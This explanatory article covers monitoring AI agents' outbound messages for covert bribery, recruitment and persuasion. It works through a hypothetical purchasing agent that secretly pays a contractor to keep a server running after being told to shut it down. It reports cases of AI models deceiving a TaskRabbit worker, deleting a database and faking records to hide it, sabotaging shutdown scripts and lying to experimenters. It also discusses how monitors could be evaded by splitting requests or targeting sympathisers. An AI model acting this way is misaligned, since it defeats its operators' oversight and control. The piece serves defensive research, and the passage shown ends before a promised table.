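# Monitoring AI Outbound Communications for Bribery, Recruitment and Persuasion Attempts

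## What the monitoring covers and how its success is measured

Monitoring outbound communications is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan a task, act through software tools, look at the result and repeat. Outbound communications are everything an agent sends beyond its own workspace, including messages, posts, payments and tool calls that reach another party. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads them and scores how suspicious they are. It is meant to catch an agent that offers outsiders something in return for help its operators would refuse, or tries to talk them into giving it.

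Companies already let AI agents deal with outsiders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes two examples. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email. For now, such agents negotiate mostly with humans.

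### A purchasing agent and one odd message

Suppose a company runs an AI purchasing agent that emails suppliers for quotes, pays invoices under £2,000 without approval, and hires freelancers through an online platform, including one who looks after a rented server. The company tells the agent to have the server switched off by Friday evening. Instead, the agent asks the freelancer to keep it running over the weekend and to add £300 to his next invoice for doing so. This is a covert offer, in which an AI offers a person or another AI a benefit in return for help and hides the offer from its operators.

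A monitor on the agent's outbound communications would have three records: the email, a tool call extending the contractor's booking on the freelance platform by three days, and a £300 payment a week later marked "weekend support". It would not have the instruction to switch the server off, which was sent to the agent, or the agent's notes, which stayed in its workspace. Without the instruction, nothing in these records looks wrong, because contractors charge extra for weekend work and the company bought a purchasing agent to settle such details.

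Bribes among humans also look like ordinary transactions. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes a hypothetical in which two companies bidding for a refinery contract hire a consultant, who passes part of his "commission" to officials at the oil ministry. Many honest consultants earn commissions, and only the destination and purpose of the money make this one a bribe.

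The amount of context the monitor gets therefore matters a good deal, and there is some evidence of this from a related problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed classifier that reviews a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages along with the tool calls. When its engineers tried the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the user's messages included, in most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A monitor reading the email about the server would face a harder version of this problem, because without Wednesday's instruction there is no sign of danger in the text.

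### Bribery, recruitment and persuasion

In UK law, offering a bribe is enough to commit bribery. The UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010* makes it an offence to offer, promise or give "a financial or other advantage" to induce someone to perform a function improperly, or to reward them for doing so. The Act's explanatory notes leave the court to decide what counts as an "advantage" using common sense. The American statute covers only bribes to foreign officials, but it is just as broad about the inducement, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as money or "anything of value".

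These laws govern people and companies, and whether an agent could break them is a separate question, but two of their features still apply here. A promise is enough, even if nothing is ever paid, and the benefit does not have to be money. The purchasing agent could have promised the contractor first refusal on next year's work or a glowing review on the platform, and neither would appear in the payment record.

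Recruitment means getting a person or another AI to join in an activity that the operators have not allowed, with or without payment. The email about the server is both recruitment and a covert offer. If the agent had simply asked, without offering the £300, an obliging contractor might still have agreed. A monitor would then have only the request to detect, which it could compare with the shutdown instruction if it had that instruction.

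A persuasion attempt is a message meant to change what its recipient believes or does, and it may leave even less evidence. The agent could have just told the contractor that switching the server off would wipe customer orders that nobody had backed up. If the contractor then decides to leave it on, the record contains an argument but no request. Persuasion counts as manipulation when it works by deceit or by exploiting a weakness, so whether this message was manipulative depends on whether the orders really were at risk. Nobody can tell that from the email, so someone has to check the server.

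Persuasion is harder to separate from the agent's proper work than bribery or recruitment. A purchasing agent that haggles over a price is trying to change what a supplier does, which is what its operators want. Offers of money are part of the job too, but an operator can at least limit the amount.

### Where a check can sit

A check that runs before a message is sent can stop it, and Anthropic's coding check works this way. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's own project, go through without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, wait for the classifier. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. A slower second pass then reasons through whatever the first one flagged. Checking in advance delays every message under review, and the verdict can be based only on what has happened so far.

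A monitor that reviews messages after they are sent can read a fortnight of traffic together and connect Wednesday's email with the following week's payment. Reid and colleagues list the review of agents' messages and planning traces among the controls that a company can apply to its own agents. But by the time of this review, the contractor has read the offer, and the sender cannot alone reverse a commitment that has crossed into another organisation. The framework treats this irreversibility as a risk factor in its own right.

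Payments allow a compromise because they can usually be delayed. Reid and colleagues suggest human review of purchases above a set value, and clearance periods during which the operators can still cancel. In their example, a procurement agent has authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Its operator cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A simple rule applied to the payment record would catch this, while letting a £300 payment for weekend support through without delay.

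Operators can also monitor the agent's model with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Reid and colleagues include techniques of this general kind among their controls for collusion, so that operators do not have to rely on observable output alone. In principle, a probe might detect something that a bland email leaves out, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model over the internet will generally not have. A warning may also come from outside the operators' systems in a recipient report, such as when the contractor tells the company or the authorities what the agent asked him to do.

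Monitoring has to cover every form of output, wherever the check sits. Reid and colleagues make this point about agents that collude with one another, which may be able to use text, images, executable code, file metadata or the timing of their actions. They also observe that agents without free-form language have fewer channels for explicit collusion. Their main recommendation for limiting free-form language is the structured handoff, in which an agent fills in fixed fields instead of writing a paragraph.

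Both points also apply, though less fully, when an agent approaches people. The company could make its agent order goods through a form with fields for item, quantity, price and delivery date. The agent couldn't use the form to plead for a server to be kept running, but it could still offer a generous price. Freelancers also expect to discuss their work in ordinary sentences, so a company that blocks free text loses some of the agent's usefulness. Monitoring also covers only the company's own systems. If a contractor has an AI assistant answering his mail, the monitor has no access to the assistant's logs, because they belong to him.

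### What can follow a flag

Operators can hold a flagged message until someone reviews it, block it outright, or send it and have a person review it later. Anthropic combines blocking with escalation to a human. The agent is told why it was refused and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. This arrangement suits an overeager but well-meaning agent, which is the case Anthropic tuned it for. If the agent has made a covert offer, holding the message makes more sense, because a refusal could lead the agent to reword the offer and try again.

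Human review can be an unreliable backstop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission requests in a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The evidence is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not working on their own code, and dangerous commands are not covert offers. Still, the decline suggests that people reviewing a long queue of flags may miss more as they go on.

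### Why the monitor should be trusted, and what that costs

A monitor that works against its operators is worse than no monitor, because the operators will trust its reports and be less careful. A trusted monitor, one that its operators have good reason to believe is not working against them, is therefore preferable. The concern is collusion, in which the monitor and the monitored model, or several monitored models, cooperate against the operators' wishes. They might do this through steganography, which is hiding a message inside another that looks innocent.

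A monitor is often trusted because it is a weaker model, less able to carry out a scheme of its own. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent safety, describes the usual arrangement, in which a trusted monitor scores an agent's outputs and sends the most suspicious to a human auditor. The survey notes that such a monitor may be unable to follow the reasoning of a more capable agent. For example, a weak monitor would probably flag an email offering £300 in cash to ignore an instruction, but it might well miss a change to the contractor's payment terms worth the same amount.

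Anthropic removes the coding agent's own prose from the record before the classifier reads it, so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool results back. A monitor of outbound email can ignore the agent's explanations of why it sent a message, but it has to read the message itself as evidence, and a capable model may have written it to be convincing.

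### Counting hits and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of covert approaches that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent communications that it flags. The base rate is the share of all outbound communications that are covert approaches. Precision is the share of flagged communications that are covert approaches.

Anthropic measured the first two of these rates for its coding check, under other names. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls made by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a detection rate of 83%. The table applies these rates to an invented stream of 100,100 outbound communications, 100 of which are covert approaches.

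| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert approaches | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Innocent communications | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |
| Total | 483 | 99,617 | 100,100 |

The base rate here is about 0.1%. Precision is 83 out of 483, or roughly one in six, so a reviewer who opens a flagged message will usually find nothing wrong with it. In symbols, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

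precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If only ten of the communications were covert approaches, the monitor would flag about eight of them and still raise the same 400 false alarms. Precision would fall to about one in fifty because covert approaches are rarer, even though the monitor is no worse at detecting them.

Operators can set the monitor to flag more readily, which reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Used alone, Anthropic's fast first pass missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. In the table's example, it would catch about ten more covert approaches but raise 8,500 false alarms instead of 400, and a person or another system would have to review them all.

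The detection rate is the hardest of the four quantities to measure, because nobody can count the approaches that nobody noticed. Researchers therefore plant known cases and count how many are caught. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers the same way, by adding bad outputs to their normal stream at their normal workload. The result depends on how realistic the planted cases are. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap may not come from artificiality alone. The real set is also so small that its nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to about 30%.

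## The argument that an AI exposes itself by making offers

An AI that cannot reach a goal alone has to contact people or other AIs for help. Each time it does, the monitor may flag the message or the recipient may report it, so the more helpers the AI needs, the more likely it is that somebody notices. This is the main theoretical case for monitoring outbound communications with an imperfect monitor. Even a monitor that misses half of all covert approaches can be useful, because an AI that needs five helpers has to get past it five times.

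The argument applies only to systems of limited ability, since a much more capable AI might not need anyone's help. Redwood Research's essay *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its fictional example, set in March 2028, such a system finds several security holes in its data centre but leaves them alone because none is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. Redwood lists influencing employees and collaborating with spies among the other things the system might try, both of which would require it to contact someone.

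### The arithmetic of repeated approaches

Suppose a monitor flags each approach with probability *d* and the recipient reports it with probability *r*, independently of the monitor and of every other approach. One approach then goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*), and *n* approaches all go unnoticed with probability

((1 − *d*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

The values in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

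| Approaches | *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.1, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 86% |
| 2 | 16% | 73% |
| 5 | 1% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 21% |

With the first pair of values, an AI has a 40% chance of escaping notice if it makes one approach and about a 1% chance if it makes five. With the second pair, five approaches go unnoticed nearly half the time. The argument therefore works with a mediocre monitor, but not with one that detects very little.

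An AI will usually have to approach more people than it recruits, because some refuse. If one person in four agrees, recruiting five helpers takes twenty approaches on average. Even with the weaker monitor, the chance that all twenty go unnoticed is only about 4%.

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too optimistic for the operators. A message bland enough to get past the monitor may also give the recipient nothing to report, and a monitor that misses one approach because of its wording will probably miss the same wording again. The formula also leaves out timing. If the contractor in the server example reports the agent's request on Monday, the company learns what happened only after the server has run all weekend.

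### Choosing whom to ask, and for what

An AI could improve its chances by writing only to likely sympathisers, who would rarely report it. Models may be able to learn this kind of selection. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes research on language models trained on user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so tests on ordinary users would have missed the problem.

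An AI that approaches only sympathisers is less likely to be reported, but the monitor still reads its messages. If no recipient reports anything, five approaches will all get past a monitor with a 50% detection rate only 3% of the time, compared with 59% if the detection rate is 10%. Operators who cannot count on recipients to report approaches therefore need a decent monitor.

The AI also has to find sympathisers, which means sending more messages to sound people out, unless it can judge them from public posts or old emails. Those sympathisers may not be able to help. An AI depends on some people more than on others, as noted in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal model of exchange between humans and AIs. To keep the server running, the purchasing agent needs the contractor who maintains it, whether or not he is sympathetic.

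An AI could also ask for small favours that have innocent explanations. A helper who doesn't know what he is part of has little to report. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a test of GPT-4 before its release. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

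Small favours achieve less, so the AI needs more of them. If an open request has a 40% chance of going unnoticed, splitting it into twenty smaller requests improves the AI's odds only if each has less than about a 4.5% chance of being noticed. That seems quite possible for a polite email about a routine matter. Splitting may well defeat a monitor that scores messages one at a time. A monitor that reads weeks of traffic together has a better chance of catching the AI, because the favours have to add up to something useful to it.

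If the AI needs only one helper, repetition no longer works so strongly against it. It may still have to ask several people, however. If each approach goes unnoticed with probability *q* and each recipient agrees with probability *a*, the AI finds a helper before anyone notices with probability

*qa* / (1 − *q*(1 − *a*))

This comes to about 14% with *q* at 40% and one person in four agreeing, and about 60% with the weaker monitor. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the formula assumes that people who agree are as likely to report the AI as people who refuse. Operators therefore cannot rely on the exposure argument where one well-placed person could do what the AI wants. They can strengthen the argument by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, so that the AI has to recruit both.

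### Flags that operators explain away

Exposure also requires the operators to take a flag seriously. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, August 2026) criticized analyses of that summer's AI incidents for either being very alarmist or greatly playing down their severity. If the operators dismissed half of the approaches they noticed, then with the first pair of values in the table, they would notice 60% of approaches but act on only 30%. The chance that all five approaches would escape a response would be about 17% instead of 1%.

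*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a more formal reason why the response matters. It models competition between aligned AI variants and misaligned ones, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The misaligned variants spread when the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction is less than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to humans. Halving the sanction therefore helps them as much as halving the detection rate.

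A flagged offer could be a meaningless glitch, since language models choose their words partly at random. Operators can test this by running the agent in the same situation many times and counting how often it makes the offer. They can also look at what the agent did next. In the server example, the email, the longer booking and the £300 payment fit together, which would be surprising if the email were a random error.

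The agent may instead have been playing a role, because someone set up a fictional scene earlier in the conversation or because it mistook a real situation for a test. The operators can look for such a scene in the agent's incoming messages. Finding one would explain why the agent made the offer, but a real contractor would still have received it, and the company would still have an agent that spends real money when it believes the situation isn't real.

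An outsider could also have planted an instruction in a web page or email that the agent read. To test for this, the operators can remove the suspect text and run the agent again. If the offers stop, the agent probably has no hidden aim of its own, but the operators have a security hole to close. These checks all require the agent's incoming text, so operators have to keep it as well as the outbound communications.

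### What an overture would prove about the AI's aims

If the operators rule out these explanations and accept that the agent tried to recruit someone, they still don't know why. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a way to organise such evidence, based on indications and warning, a method American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and military build-ups. Their report applies it to loss of control, in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI does.

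The method distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, covert offers are an indicator that a company might watch for. If its monitor then records the agent offering the contractor £300 to keep the server on, that record is an indication.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and a gradual drift in behaviour. They count recruiting human assistance through manipulation as unauthorised resource acquisition. To detect that indicator, they suggest looking for unusual software calls, unexpected network connections, odd permission requests and attempts to send data out. An ordinary email to a contractor would produce none of these signs, so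 a company that followed the list would still need a way to read the agent's messages.

The report also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across deployments. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed. A single covert offer from a deployed agent looks like Level 2. But the offer could involve deception and manipulation as well as recruitment, and under the report's criteria, two or more indicators in one system are a sign of Level 3.

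The Institute's own use of the scale shows how much it depends on judgement. The Institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, although it found that one of them combined unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The levels may help operators decide how urgently to respond, but they do not measure motive. The Institute assessed motive separately and concluded that the agents seemed focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to complete them, rather than on any broader goal.

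The most useful fact to establish about a covert offer is whether the help would advance the assigned task. If the purchasing agent still had an order to process on the server, paying the contractor to keep the server on might be an overzealous attempt to do its job. That explanation is much weaker if the agent had no work there. Operators can also finish or cancel the task and see whether the approaches continue, since an agent that was only trying to complete the order would no longer need the contractor's help.

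Another check is to state the limits more clearly and see whether the behaviour stops. The Institute wanted to see the instructions given in the summer's incidents because a badly specified limit can make an obedient model look disobedient. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models interfered with a shutdown script so that they could keep working. Clearer instructions reduced this but did not eliminate it in every model. Such persistence does not settle whether a model has an aim of its own, because its training may instead have given too much weight to finishing the task.

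Every covert offer involves concealment, which seems like strong evidence of a misaligned goal but is not conclusive, because an overzealous agent can also have something to hide. In one test by Anthropic, several models made unauthorised changes and disclosed them, while another hid its change until testers asked about it directly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover this up. It may have been hiding a failure at its task, with no larger plan.

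*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* goes further, arguing that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, an AI hiding its ability would not be evidence of misalignment. A well-meaning AI would have a reason to hide its ability too. This argument applies only partly to covert offers. An aligned AI might hide its ability to avoid a shutdown, but it is harder to see why it would pay outsiders to get around its operators.

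The best evidence would be a pattern across unrelated tasks. An overzealous agent should want different help for different jobs, so if agents that buy supplies, write code and answer customers all try to recruit people who can keep them running, their assigned tasks don't explain it well. Even then, the shared aim may be an accident of training called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal because its training did not distinguish that goal from the right one. In an example from the report, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. An agent could similarly have learned to keep servers running without any wish to deceive anyone.

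Suppose the operators think there is a 1% chance that an agent has a misaligned goal, and that such a goal would make it ten times as likely to make a covert offer. After one offer, the probability of a misaligned goal rises to about 9%. A second offer, on an unrelated task, would raise it to about 50% if the two count as independent evidence. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single offer would prove little about an agent's aims. The operators can still stop the agent after the first offer, because they don't need to know its motive to see that it has exceeded its authority.

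### Whether an AI would prefer an open deal

Some researchers want to give a misaligned AI an alternative to covert offers by paying it to reveal itself. Redwood Research suggests donating money to a foundation that would further the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and report security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explains that a misaligned AI that cannot pursue its goals under human control has little to lose by rebelling, unless it would forfeit a payment.

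Monitoring affects how much the developer would have to pay. Let *p* be the probability that a covert plan succeeds and *W* its value to the AI, while *c* is the probability that the developer honours the deal and *V* the value of the payment. Leaving aside what the AI loses by getting caught or by confessing, it should prefer the deal when

*cV* > *pW*

If the AI needs five approaches and its plan succeeds whenever all five go unnoticed, *p* is about 1% with the first pair of values in the table. If the AI also thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will pay, the payment must be worth only about 2% as much as success. With the weaker monitor, *p* is 46% and the payment must be worth 92% as much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes the general point that the lowest offer an AI would accept depends on its best alternative.

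The AI's alternative to confessing may be to do nothing. The AI in Redwood's story mostly does as it is told and waits for an opportunity. Good monitoring could make covert offers hopeless without making confession attractive, so the payment for confessing also has to be better than what the AI expects from staying silent.

Redwood notes that negotiations are riskier for the AI, because the humans may learn its secrets while the AI by default forgets the conversation. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a related point in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, saying that an AI that reveals its misalignment gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. One remedy in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is to tell every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal whether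 it is misaligned unless it accepts a deal.

The AI must also believe the offer. Developers often test models in invented situations, so the AI has reason to suspect that the deal is another test. It also lacks legal personhood, so it can't easily hold property or enforce a contract. The taxonomy therefore favours quick payments that the AI can verify and the developer cannot take back.

Covert offers have much the same problem. The contractor cannot take the purchasing agent to court if the £300 never arrives, so he may well want the money before he helps. Paying in advance leaves a payment record while an agent's operators still have time to stop the favour, but fewer people may agree to help if the agent only promises to pay.

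An AI might also approach people with offers and later come forward to claim a reward. *Transformer* warns that a bounty for evidence of past scheming could encourage a model to scheme, keep the records and sell them later. A developer would have to set the terms so that an AI earned more by coming forward before approaching anyone.

Early trials have found little sign that money persuades current models to reveal misalignment. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered a pool of $100 to models that reported their own misalignment, and questioned each model five times. Only two of Google's Gemini models claimed any of the money, for minor faults such as bias and inventing facts. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding proposal, also reports that incentives did not help to find misalignment. The rewards may have been too small, or the models may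 have had nothing serious to report.

An experiment described by *Transformer* is more relevant, because it concerned a model that had a reason to mislead its developers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it did not want to do. In some cases, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. This suggests that giving a model a way to object can sometimes lead it to do so instead of deceiving, even without payment, although an AI that admitted to a hidden goal would be risking much more than one that objected to a task.

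## Controlled tests of detecting recruitment and persuasion

The exposure argument depends on the detection rate, which researchers can estimate in simulated workplaces. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) ran one such experiment, in which one AI agent pressed another to break its operator's rule. The detectors monitored the agent under pressure, but a company worried about its own agents would want to monitor the agent applying the pressure.

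### One agent pressing another to break a rule

Raghav's two agents, a target and a peer, share a team channel. The target's routine job is to read a configuration file and write a short status report. The file also contains a secret, and the operator's rule forbids the target to copy it anywhere else. The peer needs the secret for its own job but cannot open the file, so it openly asks the target for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. Raghav counts a leak when the exact secret appears in any message, reply or file the target writes.

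The six scenarios follow one template and differ in the secret, which is a token for deploying software, an integration code, a handoff note, a reserve price in a procurement, a capacity figure or the threshold for rolling out a service. All are random strings with no real value. The rule also includes a warning that the operator will hear of any disclosure. Without a rule, targets gave up the secret in the first round or two, which left nothing to predict. With the warning, they typically refused for several rounds, and some then gave in.

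In one run, the target refused for four rounds and would not even confirm how the token began. The peer then described its request as a routine handoff between AI agents, and the target posted the token. In another run under similar pressure, the target refused every request and the peer gave up in the fifteenth round.

Raghav used two open-weight models as targets so that a probe could read their internals. Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning switched off, while gpt-oss-20b reasons privately before it answers. Because gpt-oss-20b mostly refused plain requests for the secret, its peer asked for a whole block of settings that included it. Some of gpt-oss-20b's leaks may therefore be careless copying rather than a decision to reveal the secret.

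Raghav built the detectors on one set of episodes and tested them on another. In control episodes, the peer asked only for ordinary task details.

| | Qwen3-32B, development | Qwen3-32B, test | gpt-oss-20b, development | gpt-oss-20b, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a recruiting peer | 152 | 89 | 238 | 57 |
| Of these, ended in a leak | 66 (43%) | 38 (43%) | 146 (61%) | 30 (53%) |
| Control episodes | 53 | 19 | 58 | 12 |

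No control episode ended in a leak, and neither did any of 25 further episodes in which Qwen3-32B worked alone. The peer's requests therefore caused the leaks. An automated judge classed 44 of Qwen3-32B's 66 development leaks as deliberate and 16 as accidental, such as when the target quoted the secret while refusing to share it.

### What the detectors caught

The main comparison is between three detectors that score each call, meaning each request to the target model that ends in a reply or a tool call. An activation probe reads the target's internal state just before it starts to write. Jev, a commercial text monitor that was not trained on the task, reads the conversation with the secret masked and estimates how likely the next reply is to reveal the secret. The third detector is a simple text classifier that looks at which words appear in a message and was trained on the same labelled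 calls as the probe.

Raghav compares the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen leaking call a higher score than a randomly chosen non-leaking call. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Raghav compares calls only within the same scenario and round, so a detector can't raise its AUROC by learning that leaks tend to come early.

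On the Qwen3-32B test episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, the trained text classifier 0.96 and Jev 0.75. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks calls, so an operator also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Raghav set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in the development control episodes. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls in the test episodes (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target never gave in. Jev caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls (26%) at a threshold that flagged 4.8% of the calls in episodes where the target never gave in.

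These rates are imprecise because there were only 38 leaks, but the 95% intervals do not overlap. They run from 67% to 91% for the probe and from 8% to 39% for Jev. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the model's state during its private reasoning scored 0.91. It caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 2.4% of calls in episodes without a leak. Raghav fixed that probe and its threshold before collecting the test episodes, so neither could have been tuned to them.

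Most of the probe's advantage over Jev came from training. The word-based classifier trailed the probe by only 0.02 on the Qwen3-32B test episodes, a difference that could be due to chance, and by about 0.04 on each model's development episodes. A company that rents its model could therefore train a text classifier instead of using a probe, but it would need labelled examples that resemble its own traffic. All six of Raghav's scenarios share a template, so nobody knows yet whether the classifier would do as well on ordinary correspondence.

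Access to incoming messages also improved the forecasts. Raghav asked Jev to forecast whether Qwen3-32B would leak in the current round or the next. Jev's AUROC was 0.51 when it saw only Qwen3-32B's own actions and channel messages, 0.64 when it also saw the peer's messages, and 0.66 when it also saw everything else Qwen3-32B had read. A monitor limited to outbound communications would miss most of this information, much as it would miss the shutdown instruction in the server example.

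### Late warnings and permitted disclosures

The probe gives very little warning before a leak. On the Qwen3-32B development episodes, its AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for whether the episode would ever end in a leak. When Raghav restarted episodes from the same point, they often ended differently, so the outcome may not have been settled early enough to predict. Operators could use such a probe to hold a single message, but not to predict at the start of a conversation whether an agent will give in.

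The probe also flags disclosures that the operator allows. Raghav replayed the leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing, and the probe's scores did not change. In new episodes, the probe flagged 98% of forbidden disclosures made right after the target had read the secret, but also 97% of permitted ones when the peer asked at once. When the target had not just read the secret, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. The probe therefore seems to detect mainly that a disclosure is coming. A second check would have to establish whether the agent has permission.

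Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state can reflect whether an action is authorised. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that a probe could separate unauthorised actions from the same actions when authorised, before the agent wrote the tool call. Blocking actions based on such forecasts reduced violations. However, the comparison with authorised actions was descriptive and not one of their preregistered tests. Raghav proposes training detectors on episodes where sharing is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, which would show whether detectors can learn the difference in the recruitment setting too.

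False alarms limit what an operator can do with the warnings. Only 24% of the calls that the probe flagged in Qwen3-32B's recruiting test episodes were real leaks. Leaks made up about 2% of all scored calls in the test, and covert approaches would probably be far rarer in a company's ordinary mail, so an even smaller share of flags would probably be correct there. A 5% false-alarm rate would also produce an enormous review queue in a large deployment. Halting the agent at the first flag would have stopped 30 of the 51 episodes in which the target held out and 12 of the 19 control episodes.

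A stricter threshold, set to stop about one in twenty episodes without a leak, caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Requiring a text detector to agree with the probe did not help, and the best pairing caught nine. Raghav suggests using a lenient threshold to send single calls for review and a strict one to halt an agent. The reviewer should have information that the probe lacks, such as the drafted reply.

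In this experiment, a plain text search would have beaten every detector, because each leak contained the exact secret. Probes would be more useful if the agent paraphrased the secret, but Raghav did not test that. An agreement to keep a server running has no fixed string to search for, so the probe's result on exact secrets may not apply to detecting one.

### What the test implies about catching the recruiter

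In the server example, Raghav's probe would monitor the contractor's AI assistant and signal when it was about to agree. The purchasing agent's operators would instead want a monitor that flags the request itself. Raghav did not directly measure detection of requests, but some of Jev's failures offer some evidence about it.

At a threshold set on control episodes, Jev flagged 98% of gpt-oss-20b's leaking calls in development. It also flagged 64% of the calls in episodes where the target never gave in, so it predicts leaks poorly. Raghav attributes this to Jev responding to the pressure on the target, which was present in both kinds of episode. A monitor of the recruiter should respond to that pressure, so an untrained text monitor may be better at detecting recruitment than at predicting whether it will succeed.

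This comparison was easy because the control peer never asked for the secret. A request that resembled legitimate work would probably be harder to notice. On Qwen3-32B, Jev flagged 80% of leaking calls and 35% of calls in episodes without a leak, so it did not respond to all pressure equally. Raghav also cites a 2026 study in which Tao and colleagues detected coordinated persuasion attacks between agents from their messages, which supports the idea that recruiters can be detected from text.

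### Agents told to pursue a hidden task

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, monitored the misbehaving agents themselves. In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test suite, each agent received an ordinary task to carry out with software tools. In half the runs, its instructions also contained a side task that the user had not requested and the agent had to keep hidden. The text monitors read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning or the instructions containing the side task.

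The probes are lie detectors trained on about 150,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. To monitor an agent, the researchers pause it after each step and add a question, such as whether it did anything the user did not ask for. They fill in the answer "No", then "Yes", and compare the probe's scores on the model's internal state for each answer. If the agent has been working on a side task, "No" is a lie, so the probe can flag a step that looks innocent.

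This approach is promising for covert offers. Operators could ask the purchasing agent the question after it emailed the contractor, without needing to find anything odd in the email. However, the method works only if the model represents the email as outside its job. An overzealous agent that considered the £300 a reasonable expense might sincerely answer "No".

The reported detection rates depend on an unusual definition of a violation. An AI judge marks the first step that serves the side task, and that step and every later one count as violations, even if some later steps are ordinary work. The researchers dropped runs in which the judge found no such step. A rate of 73% therefore means that the monitor flagged 73% of steps from the first marked step onward, not that it caught 73% of the agents. This rate is not comparable with the 82% in Raghav's experiment, where each leak is a single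 call.

The table gives these rates for the largest model in each of three families. "Leading probe" is the probe that did best at a false-alarm rate of 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol is a text monitor that the researchers ran through its provider.

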